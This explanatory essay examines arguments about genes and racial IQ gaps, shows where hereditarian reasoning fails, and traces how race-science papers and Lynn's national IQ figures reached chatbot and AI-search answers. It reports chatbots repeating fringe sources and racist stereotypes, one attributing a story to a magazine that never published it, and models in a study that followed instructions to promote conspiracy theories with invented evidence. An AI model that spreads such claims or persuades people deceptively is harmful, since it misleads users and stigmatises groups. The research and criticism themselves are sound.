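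Hereditarians also argue from evolution. Gene frequencies drift at random, so two long-separated populations will usually differ somewhat in their genetic average for a trait. *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* (2007) adds that heritability is similar among Black and white Americans, and raises the question of whether the same mix of causes explains differences within and between groups. Fuerst and Warne, in *When heritability within groups is informative about differences among groups*, call the title of Schraiber and Edge's paper misleading. The journal that published that paper declined to print their comment, saying it added little to the discussion.

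### Where the case fails

Jensen's calculation is arithmetically correct, and it shows that high heritability rules out some environmental explanations. If the conditions that vary within each group also cause the gap, and have the same effects in both groups, then those conditions must differ between the groups by the amounts in the table. But the calculation can't show that these are the relevant conditions. A condition that affects everyone in one group and nobody in the other can cause a gap without adding to the variation within either group. Soil explains the entire gap between Lewontin's plots, but the environmental standard deviation within each plot is zero, so by Jensen's method no difference in soil could be large enough to explain it.

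Hereditarians call such a condition an X-factor, and they reasonably ask for evidence of one. The best evidence that something like it can exist comes from changes over time. The political scientist James Flynn showed that average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by about three points a decade in the United States. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a reasoning test between 1952 and 1982. Genes can't have changed nearly enough in that time to explain the gain. The calculation would require the average environment to have improved over those 30 years by nearly 1.9 standard deviations if heritability were 0.5, or by about 3 if it were Jensen's 0.8.

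Jensen and others objected that the gains reflect narrower skills than the general ability they think lies behind the racial gap. They may be right, and the gains don't prove that environment causes the gap. But Jensen had argued that environmental differences this large are implausible, and the environment evidently did have a large effect on scores while heritability within each generation stayed substantial.

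Black and white Americans' environments also differ more than a comparison of incomes or schooling suggests. Jensen was writing only 15 years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Kleman and colleagues cite research on 36 physiological causes of death. Black Americans lost more years of life than white Americans to 28 of them, even after adjustment for age, sex and years of education. Nobody has measured all the relevant conditions on one scale, so no one can say whether the environments differ by 0.94 standard deviations, but that figure doesn't look implausible.

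Genetic drift can't tell hereditarians which population has a genetic advantage, because a difference produced by drift is as likely to favour one population as the other. Schraiber and Edge accept that evolutionary models might put a plausible range on how much genetic variation lies between groups. That would limit the size of a genetic difference without showing which group it favoured. The observed gap doesn't show this either, because environments may have created it or even reversed the gap that genes alone would have produced.

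Similar heritabilities in two groups don't show that a difference between the groups is genetic, since Lewontin's plots had identical heritabilities. *Genetic and environmental contributions to population group differences* also tries a more direct test, comparing the estimated heritability of performance on each puzzle in a reasoning test with the group difference on that puzzle. But performance on a puzzle that measures reasoning well will reflect more of anything that affects reasoning, including poor schooling, so a correlation between heritability and group differences would fit either a genetic or an environmental explanation.

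Fuerst and Warne have a point if they mean that within-group heritability becomes informative when combined with assumptions about the environment. Schraiber and Edge say this too. But Jensen's argument depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

### Why polygenic scores don't settle it

Researchers cannot rely on comparing the groups' polygenic scores instead. Coop (2019) warned in *Reading tea leaves?* that scores can differ between populations for several reasons unrelated to a genetic difference in the trait.

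One problem is confounding, in which something other than the genetic variants produces the association. If a variant is common in a prosperous region, it will predict good test scores there even if it has no effect on the brain. Researchers can remove much of this confounding by studying families. Each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so siblings differ genetically at random while sharing the same parents.

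In *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, Lin and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins to compare how strongly polygenic scores are associated with traits within twin pairs and among unrelated people. In adulthood, the association with general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people but 0.15 within pairs. Across all ages, the association within pairs was 51 to 60 percent as strong as among unrelated people, compared with 79 to 92 percent for height. Some newer scores for cognitive ability lose much less predictive strength within families, so researchers still dispute how large the drop is.

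Lin and colleagues object to calling the lost part "bias", because family background helps the score predict how unrelated people will differ. That is a fair point about prediction, but testing whether genes cause a gap between groups requires separating the effect of the variants from the effect of the homes and places where their carriers live.

Larger studies have had similar findings. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, examined the school test scores of Norwegian 10-year-olds. Common genetic variants accounted for 31 percent of the variation in scores, but only 22 percent after the researchers controlled for the parents' genes. Of the 26 variants that had a statistically significant link to scores before this control, only one remained significant, partly because the family analysis is less precise.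 *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025) combined family data from 17 cohorts and found that factors other than the direct effects of people's own variants contributed substantially to the associations for 27 of 34 traits. The main cause was probably population stratification, in which groups with slightly different ancestry also live in different conditions.

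Controlling for family still doesn't make scores comparable across populations. Researchers have built most scores from people of European ancestry, and the variants these scores count are often markers located near the variants that affect the trait. A marker may not track the same variant in a population with a different history. Scientific American describes a score that explained about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10 to 20 percent among people of other ancestries. The score from the 2018 schooling study lost most of its predictive power when its researchers tested it on African Americans.

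Unadjusted scores can show gaps between populations that don't exist. Statisticians have tried to correct for this by adjusting scores for ancestry, but the adjustment can also erase real gaps. When Kleman and colleagues applied a standard version to a score for skin pigmentation, a trait that does differ genetically between populations, the difference disappeared. For IQ, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so nobody can check whether either kind of score is correct.

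### Why ancestry studies don't isolate genes

Some researchers have instead studied people with mixed ancestry. African Americans vary in how much African and European ancestry they have. If those with more European ancestry score higher on average, hereditarians take this as evidence that genes cause the gap.

Schraiber and Edge show what such a correlation measures. Suppose the effect of the environment also changes steadily with ancestry. The average score of people with a fraction θ of their ancestry from one source population is then:

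average score = baseline + θ(G + E)

A researcher who plots scores against ancestry can estimate only the sum of genetic and environmental effects (G + E). If the average score rises by 10 points from one end of the ancestry scale to the other, genes might account for all 10 points, none of them, or minus 5.

Ancestry is correlated with environment in the United States. Kleman and colleagues describe data on African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly correlated with the proportion of African ancestry. People with more African ancestry were more likely to be diagnosed with 28 of them. A genetic explanation would require Africans to carry more of the harmful variants for nearly every disease on the list, and there is little evidence that any population carries more harmful variants overall. Unequal living conditions and medical care explain the pattern more easily.

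Comparing siblings helps only partly, because it removes differences between families but not differences in how people treat each sibling. Siblings inherit slightly different proportions of each ancestry, so researchers can test whether the one with more European ancestry scores higher. But Schraiber and Edge point out that siblings may also differ in skin colour, and people may treat the lighter one better.

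Diabetes shows how a correlation with ancestry can misleadingly suggest a simple genetic predisposition. Chakraborty and Weiss, whose work Schraiber and Edge discuss, found that diabetes became more common as the proportion of Native American ancestry rose. But earlier studies had found little diabetes among Native Americans before the Second World War. Genes may well matter, but apparently in combination with conditions that came later.

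Geneticists can sometimes explain a difference between groups. Kleman and colleagues list prostate cancer, end-stage kidney disease, skin pigmentation and the count of one type of white blood cell, but not IQ. In the cases they list, one or a few variants have large effects and differ greatly in frequency between groups. For a trait that thousands of variants affect slightly, the clean test would be to raise people from both groups in the same or randomly assigned environments, as breeders do with plants. Nobody can ethically do that with children, and the experiment would also have to control how strangers treat them.

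### A true sentence, cropped

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Among British 16-year-olds of European ancestry, genetic variation accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in IQ." This matches Malawsky and colleagues' estimate. A user then cuts the opening phrase and posts "Genetic variation accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in IQ" above a chart of average IQ by race.

The children in the study all had European ancestry, so the 56 percent can't be a share of any racial gap. Many readers will still take "the variation in IQ" to mean the gaps in the chart, and conclude that genes cause 5.6 points of a 10-point gap. Coop describes people making this same inference, assuming that genes explain a difference between groups roughly in proportion to the trait's heritability.

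The technical vocabulary makes the mistake easier to make. Taylor (1997), in *How heritability can mislead*, suggested replacing "heritability" with long-winded phrases that specify whose variation is involved, because people also use "genetic" for what caused one person's IQ. The chatbot's sentence did specify whose variation it meant, but the user removed that information by deleting six words.

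## How do race-science papers get into chatbot answers?

In January 2026 The New York Times reported that ChatGPT and Grok had answered questions about race and intelligence by citing race-science papers by a small group of fringe researchers, some of whom had also written for OpenPsych. The group had used genetic and other personal data from two studies of more than 20,000 American children. Only one member, a professor, was eligible to request the data, and he got it by giving a false description of the research.

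### Getting the data

The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort covered about 9,500 children. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study followed more than 11,000, who had regular brain scans and clinical tests and gave blood or saliva for DNA analysis. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps both datasets and releases them to tenure-track professors and senior scientists who have their institution's authorisation and explain how they plan to use the data. The NIH discourages research that could stigmatise a group.

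In April 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data. He told the NIH that he was studying sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. A month earlier John Fuerst, then a graduate student, had told him by email that this topic would be "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing races. In another email, Emil Kirkegaard said he thought they could get away with a lot if they would "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms". The emails became public through Pesta's later lawsuit against the university.

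The NIH approved the request. Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, and Pesta sent genetic data to a foreign laboratory, without permission, to predict the children's skin colour. In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published the results in *Psych*, an online journal that Pesta edited. They reported that people of mixed race scored higher if they had more European ancestry, and concluded that genes were probably the reason. Their only measure of the families' circumstances was the parents' education, so they could not adjust for income or employment. Schraiber and Edge showed that a correlation of this kind cannot separate genetic effects from environmental ones.

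A month later the NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, the agency approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended him from its repositories for three years, the harshest penalty it had ever imposed, and Cleveland State fired him the following year. Pesta told the university that he had destroyed the data, but he couldn't say for certain whether Fuerst had copied it first.

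### From the papers to Grok

The Times counted at least 16 papers that the group produced from the children's data. Some of the group's later work builds on its own earlier claims, and each new citation takes readers further from the original data and its limits. Pesta, Kirkegaard and Fuerst cited their analyses of the brain studies in later papers suggesting that a difference in intelligence accounts for the income gap between Black and white people. In April 2025 a Substack article cited one of those papers for the same claim, and an online magazine with tens of thousands of viewers picked up the article.

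The charts reached many more people. In June 2025 Elon Musk invited X users to post "divisive facts", and Lasker, who posts under the name Crémieux, replied that white people had bigger brains than Black people. The reply, which included a chart that cited the ABCD Study, got 670,000 views. Two years earlier the commentator Dinesh D'Souza had reposted another of Lasker's charts, which compared the IQs of 10-year-olds in the study by ethnic group.

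In 2023, Fuerst ranked the same children by ethnicity, with 24 children in the Vietnamese group and 17 in the Pacific Islander group. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of 17 randomly chosen children has a standard error of 15/√17, or about 3.6 points. The true average could easily be seven points higher or lower, enough to move a group far up or down a ranking.

The Times found that Grok had referred X users to the group's research more than two dozen times in the first three and a half weeks of January 2026. That is a tiny share of Grok's posts, and the count doesn't show who was asking or how often Grok mentioned a paper to criticise it. Still, the replies were public and could send people to papers they would probably never have found themselves.

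Pesta denied misleading the NIH and said he was not a eugenicist. He called his research scientifically sound and said he wanted to help Black people by finding the cause of IQ gaps. Someone could study the gaps for that reason, but his denial is hard to reconcile with the emails about disguising the research. Pesta also argued that Cleveland State had violated his academic freedom, but a federal judge ruled that it had fired him for misconduct with restricted data, not for the content of his research. An appeals court upheld the decision in November 2025.

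The scientists who run the ABCD Study defended themselves in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, emphasising that nobody had obtained the children's names or other identifying details. They accused the Times of attributing 16 papers to Pesta, who they said had published none using ABCD data. The Times had credited the papers to the group, so the two accounts conflict less than the scientists suggest. In both accounts, Pesta misled the NIH and shared the data with someone who had no right to it, and that person published material based on it.

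The scientists had known about the misuse for some time but had not publicised it widely, partly because they did not want to draw attention to the material, much of which was on blogs and in obscure outlets. That was a reasonable policy before chatbots, but a chatbot that searches the web can find an obscure paper in seconds, and it may find no criticism of the paper if experts have avoided discussing it in public. The scientists did alert journal editors and publish guidelines on responsible use of the data, but a chatbot is unlikely to find general guidelines when somebody asks about one of the papers.

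The NIH now requires users of ABCD data to complete training and pass a test, and the ABCD Study tells families that anyone with a record of data misuse is ineligible. Derrington, in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, suggests requiring researchers to work inside a central computing system that limits or prevents downloads. That would have kept the data off Pesta's home computer, but it would not affect papers already in circulation. *Typological thinking in human genomics research* also points out that race-science researchers rely heavily on data that anyone can download.

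### The IQ of Sierra Leone

Some race science in AI answers comes from a dataset of average IQs by country. Richard Lynn, who called himself a "scientific racist", and Tatu Vanhanen published the first version in 2002. In October 2024 the magazine WIRED reported that AI search tools were presenting Lynn's figures as fact, including an average IQ of 45.07 for Sierra Leone. Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, had found Lynn's figures in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. WIRED confirmed this and found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also drew on Lynn's work, according to People of Color in Tech (2024).

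If Sierra Leone's average IQ were 45, the average Sierra Leonean would score below practically everyone in a population with an average of 100, where only about one person in 8,000 scores that low. Anyone who sees such a result should suspect the test or the sample before drawing conclusions about the country.

The two decimal places make the figure look like a careful measurement. But a researcher would have to test (15/0.005)² = 9 million randomly chosen people, roughly the population of Sierra Leone, to get the standard error of an average IQ down to 0.005 points.

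Some of Lynn's national IQ figures come from small or unrepresentative samples. Riot IQ's *Average IQ by Country* reports that the figure for Angola is based on 19 people and the figure for Eritrea on children in orphanages. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that for Equatorial Guinea, Lynn and Vanhanen used scores from a school in Spain for children with disabilities and brain damage. They also seem to have left out some higher-scoring African samples without justification. The 2019 version of the dataset has measured figures for 131 countries and extrapolates figures for another 72.

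The statistician Jelte Wicherts, who co-wrote a 2010 critique of the African estimates, told Retraction Watch that Lynn's work was unsystematic and biased towards what Lynn expected to find (*Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*). Lynn's colleague David Becker has since fixed some of the problems, but Wicherts still advises against using the data until someone validates it rigorously.

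Lynn does have defenders, including the online magazine Aporia. *How to Stop Worrying and Learn to Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, calls Lynn's methods "somewhat opportunistic" but points out that nobody gives high-quality IQ tests to the whole population of a country like Malawi. Lynn had to extrapolate from whatever tests he could find. The lack of better data explains why his estimates are so poor, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

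Google blamed the shortage of good sources. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* quotes a company statement that its overviews were meant to link to high-quality content, but that for some searches "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". This is probably true of searches for a country's average IQ, but Google could choose not to show an overview when the sources are this bad.

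Some of the sources have improved since then, though an AI Overview may still include Lynn's figures. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, has listed 174 studies that use Lynn's dataset and written to 18 journals about them. By late 2025 her efforts had led to two retractions, and the publisher Elsevier was close to finishing a review of the dataset's flaws. Riot IQ, which sells intelligence tests, now explains why the national figures are unreliable and refuses to print a ranking. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that every Google AI Overview now ends with a box for follow-up questions, so a doubtful reader can ask where a number came from.

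### How a bad source becomes a confident answer

Lynn's figures can enter a model during training. When hundreds of websites copy the same table, the numbers appear hundreds of times in its training data, although they all come from one dataset. Propagandists exploit this. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the Pravda Network, a pro-Russian operation that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. Lynn's table seems to have spread without such a campaign, because website owners like rankings.

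Retrieval can produce the same mistake even if the model learned nothing false in training. In May 2024, Copilot described *Climate: The Movie*, a film that denies climate science, in much the same terms as its supporters do. Tech Policy Press' *AI-Powered Web Search Gives Climate Deniers and Conspiracy Theorists Free Rein* points out that Copilot had accurately summarised real pages about the film that were themselves wrong.

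A search for "average IQ Sierra Leone" is especially likely to go wrong in this way. A page that gives a number appears to answer the question, while a page explaining that no reliable number exists may not mention Sierra Leone. Some good publishers also try to block AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* found that 28.5 percent of Grok 4's answers about the news included a link to the BBC, compared with 0.2 percent of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles, so the difference probably reflects both which companies comply and how well their systems search. If careful publishers block chatbots and race-science blogs allow them, chatbots will have a worse selection of pages to use.

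A summary can also leave out a source's reputation. A chatbot might cite "a 2019 study in *Psych*" for the claim that European ancestry goes with higher intelligence. The citation is accurate, but it omits that one of the authors edited the journal and obtained the data by deception. It also omits that *Psych* had issued an *Expression of Concern* (2019) about an article by Lynn a month before publishing the study. The journal is now harder to look up as well, because it changed its name to *Psychology International* in 2024.

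Corrections often get lost in the same way. Gaygısız and Lajunen (2023) used Lynn's data in a paper about corruption. After a reader objected, they agreed to an editorial note saying that researchers no longer considered the data valid for the paper's findings. The note is a separate document, so a chatbot that retrieves only the paper will miss it. A chatbot can also miss the geneticists' warnings about the schooling study, which are in a separate FAQ.

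A commenter in an online discussion of the WIRED story *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity promote debunked scientific racism in AI search results* tried the Sierra Leone question on Kagi, another search engine. Its summary gave an average IQ of 45.07 from some sources and 91 from others, with different methods as a possible explanation for the discrepancy. This was better than giving 45.07 alone, but it presented the two figures as competing measurements without mentioning that the lower one might be worthless. The commenter thought the top results were racist websites that looked legitimate, so an ordinary list of links might have misled people too.

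### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias and presented Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative. It had more than a million articles within weeks.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the neutrality of the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. Four models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Overall, 39 percent of the ratings for Grokipedia articles indicated some bias, compared with 29.7 percent for Wikipedia. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians on the economic right and to be less favourable to socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia tended to favour the socially liberal.

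The percentages depend heavily on which model did the rating. DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent of the articles as neutral, and Claude only 25 percent. The comparison between the encyclopedias is more trustworthy because all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favored Wikipedia. When they repeated the ratings without the definition on a sample of 100 pairs, about 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same.

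Grokipedia's sources matter for race science as well as for politicians' biographies. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier studies that found weaker citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, especially in political and controversial articles. Those studies used Grokipedia's first version, whose articles were more than twice as long as the current ones in the sample of politicians, so the problem may have changed since. If it persists, Grokipedia could make bad sources harder to spot. Other chatbots have already cited it, and a user who sees its name under an answer would have to open the article and check its references to discover that a claim came from Lynn.

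### Chatbots against search summaries

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) suggests that chatbots can handle bad sources fairly well. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, they wrote a neutral question and a question that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

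The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR also found that chatbots left a story entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though one good link anywhere on the first page was enough for a search engine to pass.

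AI search summaries did worse on both measures. Overall, they debunked the stories more often than not, but they failed to challenge them more often than ordinary search results did. Google's overviews usually debunked the stories, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users see falsehoods. It matters less for people who deliberately ask loaded questions, and NewsGuard says its monitoring has found ideological actors citing the replies to make false claims more credible.

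Chatbots' advantage may come partly from having more room to examine their sources. Asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. The figure "45.07" lacks that kind of information. Meta AI did less well with a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so anyone who wanted to spread the story could crop the answer before that point.

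The results look encouraging compared with NewsGuard's audit from the previous year. That audit found that chatbots had stopped declining questions about the news and had become more likely to repeat falsehoods, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). But the two tests used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much chatbots improved.

In August 2026, a month after NPR's test, Google's overviews failed more crudely. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reports that a search for "I'm alone with an African" produced an overview telling the user to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A search about being alone with an Indian produced similar advice. This could have happened without any race-science paper. The words "I'm alone with" may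 have triggered standard advice for people in danger, but a Reddit user had found that only certain groups produced it, which suggests that the system had also picked up a stereotype.

Race science could be harder for chatbots than the stories in NPR's test. NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of each story, and most of the stories came from outlets with known ties to a government. Lynn's figures appear in well over a hundred academic papers, few of which have been retracted. But Lynn's critics have been publishing for decades, so a good model's training data probably covered their objections, and it can include them in an answer even when a search finds only the table.

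## Why do people treat a chatbot's answer as neutral?

A caption such as "Even the AI admits" works only if readers assume that an AI has no side in the argument. Long before ChatGPT, communication researchers and historians of science each offered an explanation for this kind of assumption. Recent experiments support both explanations, but less than one might expect. Chatbots seem to persuade people mostly through the facts, or apparent facts, they supply, and people readily accuse a chatbot of bias when they dislike its answers.

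Most of these experiments recruited ordinary American adults online. None studied extremists as a group, so they are better evidence about people who see a chatbot's answer than about people who set out to get one.

### A machine without opinions

In 1878 the French physiologist E. J. Marey predicted that graphs would soon replace words wherever scientists had to describe movement or change. He wanted instruments to record nature without human interpretation. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), and trace it through scientific atlases, the large illustrated books that taught anatomists, botanists and astronomers what to look for.

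Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose a typical or ideal specimen to draw and took pride in the experience that guided the choice. By the late nineteenth century, many scientists saw such choices as a temptation to impose their own theories on nature. They valued machines for their "freedom from will", since a machine had no theories to impose. Photography became the emblem of this ideal because the camera seemed to leave people out of the process, even though many paintings looked more like their subjects than early photographs did. But somebody still had to decide which specimen to photograph, and mechanical images eventually disappointed the atlas makers who had hoped to escape judgement altogether.

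A chatbot fits this ideal much worse than a camera. Marey's generation trusted machines because they could not interpret anything, but a chatbot has to interpret the question and the evidence in every answer. People also intervene when they choose the training text, score the replies and write the system prompt. Users see none of this work, only a text box that produces calm paragraphs, which they can easily trust as people once trusted photographs.

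### The machine heuristic

Daston and Galison's history is about scientists, so it can't show what readers today think when they see a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed a psychological explanation that experiments can test, the machine heuristic. People who use this mental rule of thumb assume that whatever a machine chooses or produces is objective and free of ideological bias.

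Sundar drew on an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass, in which participants rated identical news stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. But the computer had no such advantage in credibility, according to *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025), and the participants' favourite source was "other users".

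Later results have been inconsistent. Waddell cites a meta-analysis of 12 experiments that found no overall difference in credibility between human and automated news writing. Some experiments on divisive subjects did favour machines. In one about abortion, for example, an automated byline made readers less likely to think the story was hostile to their side.

Waddell then ran a larger test with 820 people, who each read a news article credited to either a human or an AI. Half the participants got instructions that drew attention to the author, and half read about a polarising topic instead of a data-heavy one. The byline made no significant difference to nine of the 11 outcomes, but readers found the article more authentic and more trustworthy when it was credited to a human.

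An AI's name alone didn't make Waddell's participants believe a news text. They were in much the same position as someone scrolling past a screenshot, because they read a fixed text and couldn't ask the AI anything. However, someone might distrust an AI that writes news but still accept its judgment in an argument.

The heuristic may be stronger among people who distrust the press. In interviews from October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation found that people generally trusted chatbots and distrusted news media, and that few of the chatbot users knew much about how either works. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, quotes the interviews and thinks this trust is misplaced because chatbots lean left.

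### Fact-checks from a politically opposed chatbot

If people trust chatbots because they seem neutral, a chatbot with obvious political leanings should persuade them less. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans, using two fact-checking chatbots built from the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart.

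Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust in the headline again. In one experiment, each of the 412 participants used one chatbot for half of the headlines and the other for the rest. In another, each of the 293 participants chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

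| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change when participants used both chatbots | Change when participants chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Most participants recognised the chatbots' politics, but this made little difference to how the verdicts affected their trust in headlines. The main exception was that a chatbot with opposing politics did less to raise trust in a true but politically unwelcome headline. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The chatbots were right 80 to 91 percent of the time, so the figures for wrong verdicts come from far fewer cases.

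He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic may explain why the chatbots' politics mattered so little, but they didn't compare the chatbots with human fact-checkers. The chatbots also gave reasons, usually cited at least three sources, and had instructions to include established fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. A person who did the same might have been just as persuasive. An earlier experiment by Horne, which He and colleagues cite, is better evidence for the heuristic. Among people with little trust in news organisations, warning labels attributed to an AI reduced trust in the labelled content more than labels from other sources did.

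Among participants who could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, about 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

Some experiments have found chatbot fact-checks less effective. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not generally help people tell true headlines from false ones. The study used an older version of ChatGPT, which recognised only 15 percent of the true headlines as true. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checks worked mostly for progressives. Participants judged social media posts that had been checked by an AI, by a human or not at all. They apparently didn't ask the chatbot questions themselves,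 which may be why their politics mattered more.

### How far chatbots move conspiracy beliefs

Experiments on conspiracy theories give a clearer idea of how much a chatbot can change somebody's mind. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

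In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

Participants gave almost the same bias rating to a chatbot that invented evidence and one that mostly corrected errors, placing both near the middle of the scale. These ratings also suggest that a chatbot can persuade people who don't regard it as especially neutral. Participants who trusted AI more did change their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

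The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers later told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 points with GPT-5.2, because that model usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. These results show that a capable model can be trained to resist such instructions and that several leading models had not been, though companies have since released newer ones.

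Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The chatbot could mislead people even with mostly true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, as people do when they crop an accurate answer.

In the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the false claims reversed the damage, at least right away, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But people who see a misleading screenshot on social media don't get a personal correction.

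Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are only days old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers shortly after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a chatbot that argued against their theory lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points respectively compared with talking to one about something else, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. People who had discussed the Trump shooting were also less inclined to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later, but those who had discussed Kirk's murder were no less suspicious about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

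The same researchers cite earlier work showing that a chatbot's evidence also changed minds when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Other experiments had found that facts and evidence were the main reason people were persuaded. This is a serious problem for the machine heuristic as a general explanation, because if people are persuaded mainly by the evidence, they shouldn't need to think they are talking to a machine.

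### What happens when people think ChatGPT is against them

Perceived neutrality still adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this most directly, by changing what 2,144 Americans believed about ChatGPT before they talked to it. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. ChatGPT then tried to change the participant's mind in a three-round conversation.

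Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. The strongest version also mentioned the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed him with a politician from the other party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was also lower, at 22.1 percent instead of 34.4 percent.

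Another group read that ChatGPT had biases that AI companies were trying to correct, but not which side those biases favoured. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this one did, so people seem to care more about whether a chatbot favours the other side than about whether it is imperfect. After the strongest warning, people wrote longer messages and argued more rather than simply ignoring the chatbot.

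Nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning. Some participants may not have believed the warning, so perceived neutrality could account for more than 28 percent of the effect, but this experiment suggests that most of it came from the arguments. Most people who got no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. They may have assumed it was neutral mainly because they had no reason to suspect otherwise.

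A balanced tone can create the same impression. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people trusted them more. Trusting a balanced answer makes sense when the question is about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. But Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, warned that an answer people see as neutral may not be factually correct. A chatbot that described the cause of racial IQ gaps as a question with two equally good sides would sound balanced but misrepresent the genetics.

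### Grok as a referee

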